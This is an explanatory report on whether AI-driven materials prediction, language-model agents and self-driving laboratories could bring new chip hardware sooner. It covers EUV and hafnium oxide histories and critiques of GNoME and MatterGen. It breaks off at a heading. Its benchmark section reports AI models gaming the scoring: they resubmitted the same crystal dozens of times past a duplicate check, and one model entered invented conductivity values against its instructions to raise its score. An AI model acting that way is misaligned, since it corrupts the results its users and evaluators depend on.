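# Could AI-accelerated research bring new kinds of computing hardware sooner?

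## The stages between a new device and a computer that uses it

Nearly all large AI models run on digital silicon accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). These chips compute with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and store every number as a string of ones and zeros. Physicists and engineers have also built devices that compute in other ways, such as with light or with memory cells that do arithmetic where the data are stored. Many of these work in the laboratory, but few have reached a data centre, because going from a laboratory device to volume production has usually taken decades. Researchers now use AI to look for materials, run simulations and design chips, which might bring the next such device sooner, depending on why the process takes so long.

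### From specification to working chip

The design of an accelerator starts with a specification of which calculations the chip must perform, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers describe the chip's behaviour in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language, and run simulations to find mistakes. Software then converts the code into a network of logic gates and places the gates, memory blocks and wires on the silicon. All this depends on the factory's process design kit, a set of rules and device models that designers use to simulate and lay out circuits. The kit includes the smallest gap the factory allows between two wires and a mathematical description of how its transistors switch. When the layout has passed its checks, the designers send it to the factory, a step called tape-out. An error found afterwards can delay the chip by months, because the factory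 has to produce new masks and process new wafers.

The factory prints the circuit by lithography. In *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, VerWey (2024) compares this to developing a photograph. Light shines through a mask with the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, leaving the pattern in the coating. Etching and deposition then turn the pattern into structures of silicon, metal and insulator, and the factory repeats the sequence dozens of times to build up the layers. It then tests the chips. The share that work is called the yield, and when the yield is low, the price of each good chip has to cover the cost of many bad ones. The good chips go into packages, usually together with memory, and onto boards. They also need compilers that translate AI models into the chip's instructions, and software libraries of fast routines for common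 operations.

### Kinds of novel hardware

Novel computing hardware uses devices or physical principles other than those of today's digital silicon chips, or needs a new material in the transistor or memory cell. It has to beat the digital silicon accelerators already in use. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year roadmap from universities and chip companies, lists analogue, photonic and neuromorphic machines among the candidates. Superconducting and reversible computing have smaller followings. Designs within each family differ a good deal, so estimates of how much each family can reuse existing factories are approximate.

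| Kind | How it computes | What it can reuse of an existing chip factory |
|---|---|---|
| Photonic | Light does the multiplications as it passes through guides and filters on a chip | Most of it for the optical circuit; the lasers usually need other materials |
| Analogue in-memory | Currents through an array of memory cells add up to the answer, so the data need not move | Nearly all with conventional memory cells; new cells need extra layers |
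| Neuromorphic | Circuits imitate neurons, which communicate in brief electrical spikes | All of it for circuits of ordinary transistors; less with new memory devices |
| Superconducting | Junctions without electrical resistance switch at a few degrees above absolute zero | Printing and deposition tools, but with a separate process for metals such as niobium |
| Reversible | Circuits avoid erasing information and recover much of the energy of each switching step | Nearly all in versions that use ordinary transistors |
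| New transistor or memory materials | The circuit can stay digital; the switch or storage cell contains a different substance | Anything from nearly the whole line to printing tools alone |

The category has no clear boundary. *Unconventional Computing*, a survey by the Geneva science foundation GESDA, says that Intel's Hala Point joins 1,152 neuromorphic chips to emulate up to 1.15 billion neurons. But those chips use digital transistors, so only their architecture is new. BrainScaleS, an analogue neuromorphic system that runs in continuous time, fits the definition better.

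Access to existing factories helps a great deal, but other obstacles remain. Silicon photonics lets companies make optical processors with the chip industry's own technology, and GESDA considers the field close to a commercial breakout. However, the light's wavelength, which is measured in micrometres, limits how small the parts can be. Neuromorphic machines can also be made on standard production lines, but they lack shared software frameworks and efficient training methods.

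### Seven stages, many learning cycles

A new physical effect passes through seven stages before it does useful work in a computer.

1. Material. Researchers find a substance with a useful property and learn to produce it reliably, usually as a thin film.
2. Single device. They build one switch, memory cell or optical element and measure how it behaves.
3. Simulation model. They condense the measurements into equations that circuit software can use. These equations later go into the process design kit.
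4. Circuit and layout. Designers combine many devices into a circuit, place them on the silicon and tape out a test chip.
5. Fabrication process. A factory fits the device into its sequence of steps and adjusts temperatures, gases and film thicknesses until the yield is acceptable.
6. Reliability testing. Engineers stress the chips to predict whether they will last.
7. Volume production with software. A company pays for capacity, finds customers and supplies the compilers and libraries they need.

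In practice the stages overlap, and trouble in a late one can send engineers back to the material. Two memory projects at GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, are in the middle stages. With the Israeli firm RAAAM, it has sent the design of a test chip for a denser on-chip memory to be manufactured, and the two companies plan to give lead customers design access in early 2027. For resistive memory, which stores a bit as a high or low electrical resistance, it released a preliminary design kit and planned volume production for 2026, as Silicon Semiconductor's *GlobalFoundries introduces 22FDX+ RRAM technology for wireless and AI applications* reported. The late stages are slow for established technologies too. Micron is already raising the share of usable chips from its next process for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and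 NAND roadmap* gives the second half of 2027 for mass production.

Each stage proceeds through learning cycles, in which researchers choose an experiment, make a sample or wafer, measure it and decide what to change. For a material, a cycle can mean making one more film with slightly more of an additive. For a device model, engineers measure a batch of devices, fit the equations, find where the fit fails and measure again. In layout, the sample is a computer run and a cycle may take hours, until the tape-out, when a single cycle takes months while the factory makes the chip. In the fabrication process, a cycle is a batch of wafers with one setting changed. Reliability tests can also be slow. An early test of hafnium oxide memory kept devices at 125 °C for a thousand hours, nearly six weeks, according to eeNews Europe's *Qimonda's late legacy*.

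If the cycles run one after another, a stage takes the number of cycles times the length of each, plus any time spent waiting for money or customers. Two histories show the rough proportions.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a method of printing chips, is an unusually well-documented case of new physics entering chip factories. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, but air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It produces the light by firing lasers at 50,000 drops of tin a second.

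American researchers began to study imaging with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in 1981, for microscopes and telescopes. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT demonstrated its use in lithography, with a resolution of 4 micrometres. By 1990 a team at AT&T had printed patterns down to 50 nanometres, eighty times finer, according to *EUV Lithography*. If a printed pattern counts as the equivalent of a single working device, EUV lithography had completed that stage by 1990, twenty-nine years before the first products.

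EUV lithography had little support at first. In 1986, Kinoshita's audience doubted that he had made an image. The same year, reviewers for the US government criticised a proposal from AT&T and wrote that silicon circuits would never need features of 0.1 micrometres. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, NTT preferred other kinds of lithography, and Kinoshita carried on with about five colleagues. Larger sums came from the US defence research agency DARPA in 1991 and from Intel, which approved $200 million in 1992. When the US Department of Energy later ended its funding for the national EUV programme, Intel paid to keep the researchers together. In 1997, Intel and its partners committed $250 million through a new consortium, which hoped to have a machine ready for factories in 2004.

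It missed that date by many years, and VerWey gives reasons of both kinds. Light sources were too weak and wore out, masks had defects, and the light-sensitive coatings were not good enough. The crash of 2001 cut chip sales by 32 percent and reduced research budgets. Engineers had also improved the older deep-ultraviolet machines much more than the industry had expected. Those machines can make a 7-nanometre chip, though they need 34 lithography steps where EUV needs nine, so chipmakers had less reason to hurry. In 2012 ASML, the Dutch company that by then was the only one still developing EUV machines, ran short of cash, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to put in a total of $6 billion.

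Money alone was not enough to make extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography ready for volume production. Nanowerk (2014) reported that industry and governments had spent $15–20 billion, yet the light source produced only 10 to 15 watts. Volume production needed at least 100 to 125 watts, and the goal was 250. A weak source means a longer exposure for every wafer, and a factory needs high throughput to recover the price of the machine. ASML had shipped its first production system in 2013, but the first products made with EUV did not come out until 2019.

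### Ferroelectric hafnium oxide memory

Chip factories already used hafnium oxide, which gave it a head start that EUV lacked. A ferroelectric material stays electrically polarised in one of two directions after the voltage is removed, so it can store a bit without power. Commercial ferroelectric memories relied on lead zirconate titanate. Manufacturers could not shrink these memories below the 130-nanometre generation because the material is hard to deposit and its ferroelectric effect weakens in thin films. Hafnium oxide was a standard insulator in transistors, and nobody expected it to be ferroelectric.

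In 2007 Tim Böscke, a doctoral candidate at the German memory maker Qimonda, discovered ferroelectricity in hafnium oxide by accident. He was adding other elements to the material to make a better insulator when he noticed odd peaks in his electrical measurements. In Semiconductor Engineering's version, Qimonda overheated the material by mistake. Before Qimonda went out of business in 2009, NaMLab, a Dresden laboratory it had set up with the city's technical university, acquired the patents and know-how. NaMLab's researchers spent four to five years characterising the material, partly to make sure the effect was real. Böscke, Müller and colleagues (2011) published the discovery, along with the first transistors based on it, in *Ferroelectricity in hafnium oxide*.

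By about 2014 GlobalFoundries had produced samples in its 28-nanometre process. *A 28nm HKMG super low power embedded NVM technology* describes how NaMLab, Fraunhofer and GlobalFoundries later built a complete memory into that process with two extra masks. Yields of the ordinary memory circuits on the same wafers stayed high, according to *FeFET*, a status report on the GlobalFoundries technology. The new layer therefore did not damage the rest of the chip, which is the usual worry when a factory introduces a new material.

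Yet no product was in volume production in 2026. In June, Fraunhofer announced that its researchers and GlobalFoundries had embedded ferroelectric cells in a newer process, and presented this as proof that industry could manufacture them. The Belgian institute imec showed capacitors that survived more than ten trillion cycles, but their manufacturing consistency and long-term reliability still need work, according to IO+'s *Scientists crack key barrier in AI memory technology* (2026). Ferroelectric Memory Company (FMC), which grew out of the Dresden research in 2016, had no memory chips of its own early in 2026, only blocks for use inside other companies' chips, according to heise online's *Memory chip company FMC keeps working on semiconductor plant near Magdeburg*. FMC wants to build a factory for about €3 billion and has asked for €1.3 billion in state aid. In August, Realtid's *Tyskt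 genombrott ska rädda AI-boomens energikris* described the financing as unresolved. FMC and its partner EUCLYD, a Dutch chip designer, aim to have commercial products in 2029, according to IO+'s *After €200M round, EUCLYD teams with FMC on sovereign AI* (2026).

Peter Pöchmüller, whose company Neumonda works with FMC, said in Evertiq's *Can memory manufacturing return to Germany?* (2026) that the technology is "not so disruptive" because researchers have understood hafnium oxide for years. That is a fair point about the material, but it does not explain why the later stages have taken so long.

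### Counting the years

The last column below counts the years in which a lack of money or urgency visibly slowed the work. These counts are estimates, because neither history divides cleanly into engineering and waiting.

| Case and stage | Period | Years | Slowed by money or market |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV: mirrors and first images (material, single device) | 1981–1993 | 12 | about 5 |
| EUV: components and imaging systems (design) | 1993–1997 | 4 | under 1 |
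| EUV: prototypes and test chips (process development) | 1997–2010 | 13 | about 4 |
| EUV: pre-production machines (process development) | 2010–2013 | 3 | under 1 |
| EUV: from first production machine to first products (reliability, volume) | 2013–2019 | 6 | none apparent |
| Hafnium oxide: material and single device | 2007–2011 | 4 | none apparent |
| Hafnium oxide: characterisation up to first factory samples | 2011–c. 2014 | 3 | none apparent |
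| Hafnium oxide: circuits, factory process and reliability | c. 2014–2026 | 12 so far | at least 1, probably more |

By this count, about ten of EUV's thirty-eight years were slow, and research continued through all ten. The figure is arguably higher. If the older machines had reached their limit around 2005, as the industry once forecast, chipmakers would have had strong reason to spend more and sooner, and some of the technical years might have gone faster too. For hafnium oxide, the uncertainty is about the last twelve years. FMC has been seeking money for a factory since the summer of 2025. Before that, it is difficult to tell whether unsolved engineering or reluctant buyers caused the delay, because customers who doubt a memory's reliability will not order it, and without orders few companies will pay for the wafers needed to settle the doubt. The market is hard in any case. In *Ferroelectrics*,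 a 2026 lecture, the Stanford electrical engineer Wong lists phase-change memory, once a leading candidate, among the technologies that companies have given up.

In both cases the early stages took less time than the later ones. Hafnium oxide went from an accidental measurement to factory samples in about seven years, and the later stages have taken twelve years so far. A better search for materials would therefore affect a fairly short part of the process, although it might let the process start sooner. The longer part consists of repeated cycles of making devices in a factory or testing them in an oven.

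## Predicting new materials with AI

Tim Böscke discovered ferroelectric hafnium oxide by accident, and materials scientists would like to depend less on luck. They calculate which combinations of elements should form a stable crystal with a useful property, then try to make only those. With AI, these calculations take much less computing power, and the lists of candidates are much longer. How much time this saves depends on how many of the predicted compounds a laboratory can make and whether they behave as calculated.

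### Stability and the convex hull

A search starts with candidate crystals, which a program often generates by replacing one element in a known crystal with a similar one. A neural network trained on earlier quantum calculations estimates the energy of each candidate, and the program discards the unpromising ones. It then runs density functional theory (DFT) on the rest. DFT is the standard approximate quantum calculation, and it works out a crystal's energy from the density of its electrons. The network is also trained on the results, so its estimates improve from round to round. A DFT calculation takes hours, while an attempt to make the compound can take months, as Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*.

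A low energy does not by itself make a crystal stable, because the same atoms might reach a still lower energy as a mixture of other compounds. Suppose that elements A and B form one known compound, AB. By convention the pure elements have an energy of zero. AB has an energy of −400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. A program proposes a new crystal, A₃B, and DFT puts its energy at −150 meV per atom. The four atoms in A₃B could instead form two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, with an average energy of

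(2 × 0 + 2 × (−400)) / 4 = −200 meV per atom.

A₃B's energy is 50 meV above that of a mixture of A and AB, so it would release energy by breaking up into them. If DFT had given −230 meV for A₃B, it would be 30 meV below the mixture and the program would list it as stable.

On a graph of energy against composition, straight lines between the points for A, AB and B form the convex hull, which marks the lowest energy that any mixture can reach. With three or more elements, the lines become surfaces, but the comparison is the same. Many searches also include crystals slightly above the hull, because DFT energies have errors.

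The result depends on which competing compounds the database contains. Without AB in it, the program would compare A₃B only with the pure elements and list it as stable even at −150 meV. The hull also describes perfect crystals at absolute zero. Many compounds on it are hard to make, and some above it occur in nature (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*). Ferroelectric hafnium oxide is above the hull because the ordinary form has a lower energy, but the ferroelectric form survives in thin films with suitable additives. A search that kept only the crystals on the hull would have excluded Böscke's discovery.

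### GNoME's 380,000 crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced the results of GNoME, a very large search of this kind. The company claimed 2.2 million new crystals, of which it expected 380,000 to be stable, and called this "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*. It also said the search had expanded the number of known stable materials tenfold.

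Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the list and published their criticism in April 2024. They found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility", as quoted by The Stack. Many entries were known crystals with one element replaced by a chemically similar one. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "material", which they would reserve for compounds with some demonstrated use. Robert Palgrave of University College London told 404 Media that the list included H₂O₁₁, a formula that most high school students would find wrong.

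Cheetham and Seshadri considered the approach sound and found most of the overall compositions credible, but they wanted searches to target a specific need. Cheetham said he would not comb through two million compositions to find a material for a particular job.

DeepMind replied that it stood by all the claims in its paper. It said it had deliberately reused known structures with different elements, and that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) later matched seventeen GNoME structures to recent entries in a database of measured crystals. The two counts may well cover different things. But even hundreds would be less than 0.3 percent of the 380,000, and chemists presumably tried the compounds that looked easiest to make. The successes therefore confirm that some predictions are right, but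 they don't give a success rate for the whole list.

For computing hardware, the more serious objection is probably that the predicted materials may not be useful. A new memory or transistor needs a crystal that switches, stores a charge or conducts in a particular way, and a low energy is not evidence that a crystal will do any of these things. Researchers still have to calculate or measure those properties for each candidate.

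### Elements that share a place

Cheetham and Seshadri also noticed that many GNoME entries put similar metals in a regular pattern that is unlikely in reality. A DFT calculation assigns every atom its own place, but in a real crystal two similar elements often occupy the same set of places at random (substitutional disorder).

Higher temperatures favour disorder in crystals. A crystal tends towards the arrangement with the lowest free energy, F = E − TS, where E is the energy, T the temperature and S the entropy, which grows with the number of ways to arrange the atoms. When two elements share a set of sites at random in equal numbers, each site adds k ln 2 to the entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This lowers the free energy by about 18 meV per site at room temperature and about 76 meV at 1,000 °C, a typical temperature for making such compounds. As a rough rule, an ordered arrangement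 is stable only if its energy is lower than that of the disordered one by more than this amount.

Many of the atomic arrangements GNoME predicts have almost no energy advantage over versions with similar elements swapped. In *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026), researchers used DFT to calculate how much such swaps raise a crystal's energy. The median increase was 0.1 meV per atom in 23 GNoME crystals, compared with 36 meV in ten crystals known from experiments. The researchers had picked the 23 from entries that already looked suspicious, so the result is better evidence of how the error arises than of how often it does.

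Jakob and colleagues estimated how many of the materials in GNoME are likely to be disordered. They trained a neural network to predict the probability that a compound is disordered from its chemical formula alone, using 60 percent of a set of 118,684 structures from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a large collection of experimental results. The network correctly classified 90 percent of the formulas held back from training, compared with 65 percent for a rule that labels every compound "ordered". The team then applied it to 554,054 GNoME entries on or within 1 meV of the hull. Of these, 84 percent had a predicted probability of disorder above 50 percent, and 80 percent had one above 70 percent.

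Jakob and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is uncertain because GNoME's formulas differ a good deal from those in the training data. Many contain four or more elements, and disorder is more common in such compounds. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) allowed for this by comparing only compounds of three elements. The same network classed 59–65 percent of these as disordered in GNoME, but only 35–39 percent in Alexandria, another large database of predicted crystals. So the choice of formulas explains more of the problem than the number of elements does.

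*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports a much smaller figure, finding a known disordered counterpart for 0.73 percent of a sample of GNoME structures. It counts only disordered crystals that someone has already made and recorded, and describes the result as a lower bound. The true share could be anywhere between the two figures, though the energy calculations make a very low value implausible.

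A disordered compound can still be useful, and some battery researchers seek disorder out. The ordered version can also give a rough idea of the real compound's properties. But sometimes disorder removes the useful property. Jakob and colleagues mention LiMoN₂, which a research group had identified as a promising superconductor in a computer search. The group later found that disorder spoils its superconductivity.

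### Thirty-four predictions in the laboratory

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida (2026) tested predictions for 34 three-element compounds from Alexandria and two similar databases, the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database. Each compound was on or very near the hull in at least one database. The researchers melted the ingredients together in an electric arc, reheated some samples for a week at 1,000 °C, and identified the products with X-rays.

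| Result | Number of compounds |
|---|---|
| A predicted stable structure | 6 |
| Another ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A related crystal with the predicted order missing or unconfirmed | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

The team later found two of the six successes in the older literature. A third, YAl₃Cu₂, had a new composition but a structure already known for the same elements. The other three compounds, 9 percent of the attempts, were new and formed as predicted. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that claimed a much higher success rate, counted partly disordered versions of its targets as successes.

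Hull energies, which compare a compound's calculated energy with that of competing mixtures, predicted poorly which compounds would form. TiPt₅Si formed, with a calculated energy 17 to 26 meV below the competing mixtures, depending on the database. TiPt₅Ge was calculated to be slightly more stable, at 19 to 34 meV below, but the furnace produced platinum and a platinum–germanium compound instead. The databases also disagreed. For Ti₂Pt₈Ge, one gave an energy 45 meV below the competing mixtures and another gave 103 meV above.

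The disorder network did better, at least on the problem it addresses. It had assigned a probability of disorder of 20 percent or less to every compound that formed a predicted stable structure, and above 50 percent to nine of the ten crystals with missing or unconfirmed order. A laboratory could have used it to skip most of those ten. However, several of the targets that broke up into other compounds had a probability close to zero, so a laboratory would need a second filter to catch them.

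The test used only one quick method and only compounds that suit it. Some of the compounds that failed to form might do so with slower heating or different ingredients. The choice of targets also matters a great deal. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Gautier's group searched a single, well-understood chemical family and made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted. Another group, which looked for sulfides and selenides, attempted 15 and made none. A laboratory needs about eleven attempts per new compound at the Florida rate and barely more than one at the Gautier group's rate, so chemical knowledge about where to look may save more time than a longer list of candidates.

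### Starting from the property

Generative models partly meet Cheetham's wish for a search with a specific need in mind. Microsoft presents its model MatterGen as an alternative to screening. Instead of filtering a list of candidates, the user specifies a property, such as a magnetic density or a resistance to compression, and the model generates crystals that should have it. MatterGen is a diffusion model, a type also used to generate images. It starts from a random arrangement and gradually refines the choice of elements, the positions of the atoms and the shape of the repeating unit, according to the reviewers' file for *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025). People still have to decide which property to ask for. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid battery materials, where researchers must judge whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is holding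 the field back most.

Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, compared four generative techniques with two older, simpler methods. Ion exchange, an older method that swaps elements in known compounds, produced more crystals that were both new and stable than the generative models did, but many closely resembled known ones. The generative models were better at proposing new structural frameworks. For hardware, a new framework could be more useful than another variant of a known crystal, if a laboratory can make it.

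The example Microsoft showcased was TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. MatterGen generated it for a target bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. Researchers then made a sample and measured 169 gigapascals. In the sample, the tantalum and chromium atoms shared the same crystal sites at random, whereas MatterGen had predicted a regular pattern.

Juelsholt argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, published after peer review in April 2026, that the compound was not new. Researchers had reported a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium in 1971 and published its structure in 1972. The data that the MatterGen team used included both this oxide and several artificially ordered versions of it. The two teams' structures look different because each team chose a different starting point to describe the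 same repeating unit, but they match when one is rotated by a quarter turn.

The exact composition that MatterGen generated, with twice as much chromium as tantalum, does not seem to have been in the literature, and Juelsholt accepts this. But tantalum and chromium can mix in this structure over a wide range of proportions, so a program could generate any number of "new" compounds by choosing proportions that nobody has tried. He would count such a composition as a discovery only if it had notably better properties, and the known compound, at 181 gigapascals, is closer to the requested 200 than MatterGen's.

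Juelsholt also doubts that Microsoft's partners made the compound they intended to make. Their analysis of the X-ray data assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated proportions. When he repeated the analysis with realistic vibrations, he got 43 percent tantalum and 57 percent chromium, which is closer to the known compound than to MatterGen's. He concedes that his figures could be off because he lacked the details of the X-ray instrument.

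Juelsholt did not contact the MatterGen team before publication. In June 2026, a Microsoft page still described TaCr₂O₆ as a novel material. He found no other known compounds among the model's published predictions, apart from some iron oxides that the MatterGen team had itself flagged as probably disordered. His case is therefore stronger against the showcase compound than against MatterGen as a whole. It shows that someone trained in crystallography still has to check each result, which takes much longer than generating it.

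### Language models and the missing recipe

Large language models can now run much of such a search themselves. They propose candidates, write and start the simulations, and choose what to try next. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, published in August 2026, tested seven of them on a problem from chip design. Chipmakers want to stack memory on top of logic because moving data over longer distances uses most of the energy in an AI accelerator. But the insulating layers in such a stack trap heat. Silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, has a thermal conductivity of only about 1.4 watts per metre-kelvin.

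Each model had to find new insulators that met all of the following conditions in simulation:

- a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre and kelvin
- a dielectric constant below 10, since a high value slows the signals in nearby wires
- a Young's modulus of at least 20 gigapascals and a shear modulus of at least 6, so that the layer can bear mechanical stress
- dynamical stability, which means that the atoms return to their places after a small disturbance

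Each run used 30 to 100 million tokens, or fragments of text. Together the models produced more than 500 candidates that the company describes as previously unknown. The company also asked the models for a recipe for each candidate, including the ingredients, deposition method and temperature. Thin-film specialists wrote the criteria for judging the recipes, and another language model applied them after the specialists had checked its grading.

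| Model | Computed materials per run | Recipes with critical flaws | Plausible recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 81% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 96% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | not given | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | not given | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 88% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | not given | 0 |

Only one of more than 500 recipes was good enough for a reviewer to try. The most common flaw was that the recipe had no reasonable way of forming the intended crystal, and some recipes were dangerous. In August the company was trying to make the one compound with a plausible recipe but had not yet succeeded.

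The number of candidates should also be treated with caution. On one earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing ever larger blocks of the same crystal, which the duplicate check missed. Claude Opus 5 did this ten times on another run. Fable 5 also made 15 submissions in a row with invented values for thermal conductivity, although the instructions asked for measured ones and warned that the grader would recalculate them. On that run it was working through a series of thin diamond-like films with slightly different amounts of hydrogen, because each new composition would add to its score. A chip engineer would probably regard these films as one idea, even though they may count as different compounds.

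Discovered Materials is a start-up with a commercial interest in the outcome. Its founders set it up in March 2026, according to Mint's *Meet Akash Ramdas and Advaith Sridhar*, and it raised $9 million in August to build AI agents that find materials for chips. The company offers both simulation and synthesis, so it stands to benefit from a benchmark on which general-purpose models do well at simulation and badly at synthesis. Ramdas said the company had already made heat-conducting materials as good as products that large chemical firms had spent years on, according to Business Standard's *AI materials startup Discovered Materials raises $9 million seed round*. That claim comes from a funding announcement, and a buyer would want independent measurements.

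Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that in November the company offered $1 million in prizes for solutions to five open problems, which academic advisers helped choose. The problems concern effects that physicists observe but cannot explain, so they test understanding more than the ability to generate candidate materials. Before the announcement, the company had AI agents work on each problem for several days, but they made little progress. Sridhar, the other founder, nevertheless expects to find an industrially useful material in less than a year.

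The recipes may be poor partly because published papers usually leave out failed attempts and the small adjustments that experienced chemists make without writing them down. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on unpublished failures predicted the right conditions for new vanadium compounds better than experienced chemists did. If that holds more widely, language models could improve considerably once laboratories record their failures. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, also blame scarce data and the complexity of synthesis, and argue that AI needs to be combined with chemical insight.

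### Productivity and production chips

A widely publicised estimate of how much AI speeds up industrial materials research should not be used in any forecast. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials once they had an AI tool. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research. The true effect could be smaller or larger.

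A crystal from one of the recent AI searches is unlikely to be in a production chip yet. Hafnium oxide took about seven years to reach factory samples. At that pace, a crystal picked from GNoME's list on the day of publication, and made without trouble, would reach the same stage only in late 2030. The Materials Genome Initiative, a US government programme, puts the usual time from designing a new material to using it in chip manufacturing at 25 years. In 2024 it set a goal of cutting this to under five years with the help of AI.

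Heat-conducting insulators might reach production chips sooner than a new memory material. They do not switch or store anything, so engineers can skip much of the work on devices and circuits. Manufacturers would still have to deposit the layer evenly over a whole wafer, at temperatures the finished transistors underneath can withstand, and show that it does not crack or contaminate the chip.

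## Laboratories that run their own experiments

A predicted compound becomes useful only when someone finds a way to make it, which usually takes many attempts. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment, and robots carry it out and measure the result. This can shorten the search by running more experiments a day or by needing fewer experiments to reach the goal. The best-known laboratory of this kind makes powders, but computing hardware depends mostly on thin films, which are slower to make and harder to judge.

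### Choosing the next experiment

Suppose a laboratory wants a ferroelectric film that switches at a low voltage. It has to reduce the coercive field, the electric field at which the film's polarisation flips, measured in megavolts per centimetre (MV/cm). Researchers can vary the gas flow, the temperature and the power that drives each ingredient onto the wafer. Each film takes hours to grow, so they cannot try every combination.

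Most self-driving laboratories choose their experiments with Bayesian optimisation. The software fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any combination of settings, the model gives a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ, which indicates how far off the prediction could be. The standard deviation is small near settings the laboratory has already tried and large far from them.

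The software then needs a rule that weighs a good prediction against a large uncertainty. A common choice is the expected improvement (EI). This is the average amount by which a new film would beat the best one so far, counting a film that fails to beat it as zero:

EI = (b − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (b − μ) / σ

Here b is the lowest coercive field measured so far, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. Say that b is 3.0 MV/cm and the software is comparing two films:

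| | Predicted field μ | Standard deviation σ | Chance of beating 3.0 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 2.9 | 0.1 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Film B | 3.1 | 0.5 | 42% | 0.15 |

Film A will probably be a little better than the current best. Film B will probably be worse, but it could be much better, so its expected improvement is higher and the laboratory makes it first. If B comes out at 3.4, the software refits the model with the new result. The model then predicts poor values around B with more confidence, and the laboratory will probably make film A next.

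Other rules work on the same principle. In *An Automated Magnetron Sputtering Chamber for Ferroelectric Thin Film Deposition*, Udovenko, Mercer and colleagues (2026) grew the film with the lowest predicted coercive field if that prediction had fallen by more than 5 percent since the previous round. Otherwise they grew the film with the most uncertain prediction.

A Gaussian process normally assumes that similar settings give similar results. This assumption can fail for crystals, because a small change in temperature may produce an entirely different crystal. In *Active learning molecular beam epitaxy of complex quantum materials*, Bollampally, Sankar and colleagues (2026) therefore used a different kind of model, designed for abrupt boundaries. They started from fewer than twenty growths, and four more rounds halved the model's prediction error to about 10 percent.

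### Fewer experiments, or more per day

Researchers measure the saving in experiments by dividing the number a reference method needs to reach a certain result by the number the algorithm needs. This ratio is called the acceleration factor. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected the published factors and found a median of 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100.

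These factors probably overstate what a good laboratory would gain, because the baseline is usually random sampling, which no experienced researcher would use. Only seven of the review's 33 factors come from new physical experiments; the others come from old data or simulations. The factor of 100, for instance, comes from comparing 100 steps with 10,000 random samples in a computer model of palladium films. The factor also depends on the goal. One project on the toughness of small structures appears twice, with a factor of 18 for matching the best result of a grid search and 56 for a more demanding target.

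Only one entry compares Bayesian optimisation with people. To find the best temperature for a synthesis, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten, a factor of 1.3. In a harder contest, 50 expert chemists tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten variables. They were ahead for the first five experiments. By the fifteenth the algorithm had overtaken them on average, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The algorithm's advantage over experts therefore seems small in simple problems and larger when there are many settings to adjust at once. Film growth has many settings, so the algorithm should help more there.

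Laboratories mostly publish how many experiments they run per day, without comparing that rate with manual work. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, for example, ran about 21 a day. Polybot at Argonne National Laboratory is an exception. It screened 90,000 combinations of materials in weeks, which would typically take months by hand, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026) in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*.

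The A-Lab reaches its high daily rate by running samples in parallel, with up to eight in each of four furnaces. Each sample still spends more than two hours warming to 300 °C, then heats further and stays at its final temperature for four hours. Running samples in parallel works well for independent recipes but helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last one.

The two gains multiply. A laboratory that runs twice as many experiments a day and needs a sixth as many in total would finish in a twelfth of the time, provided its measurements are as reliable as before.

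### The A-Lab and its correction

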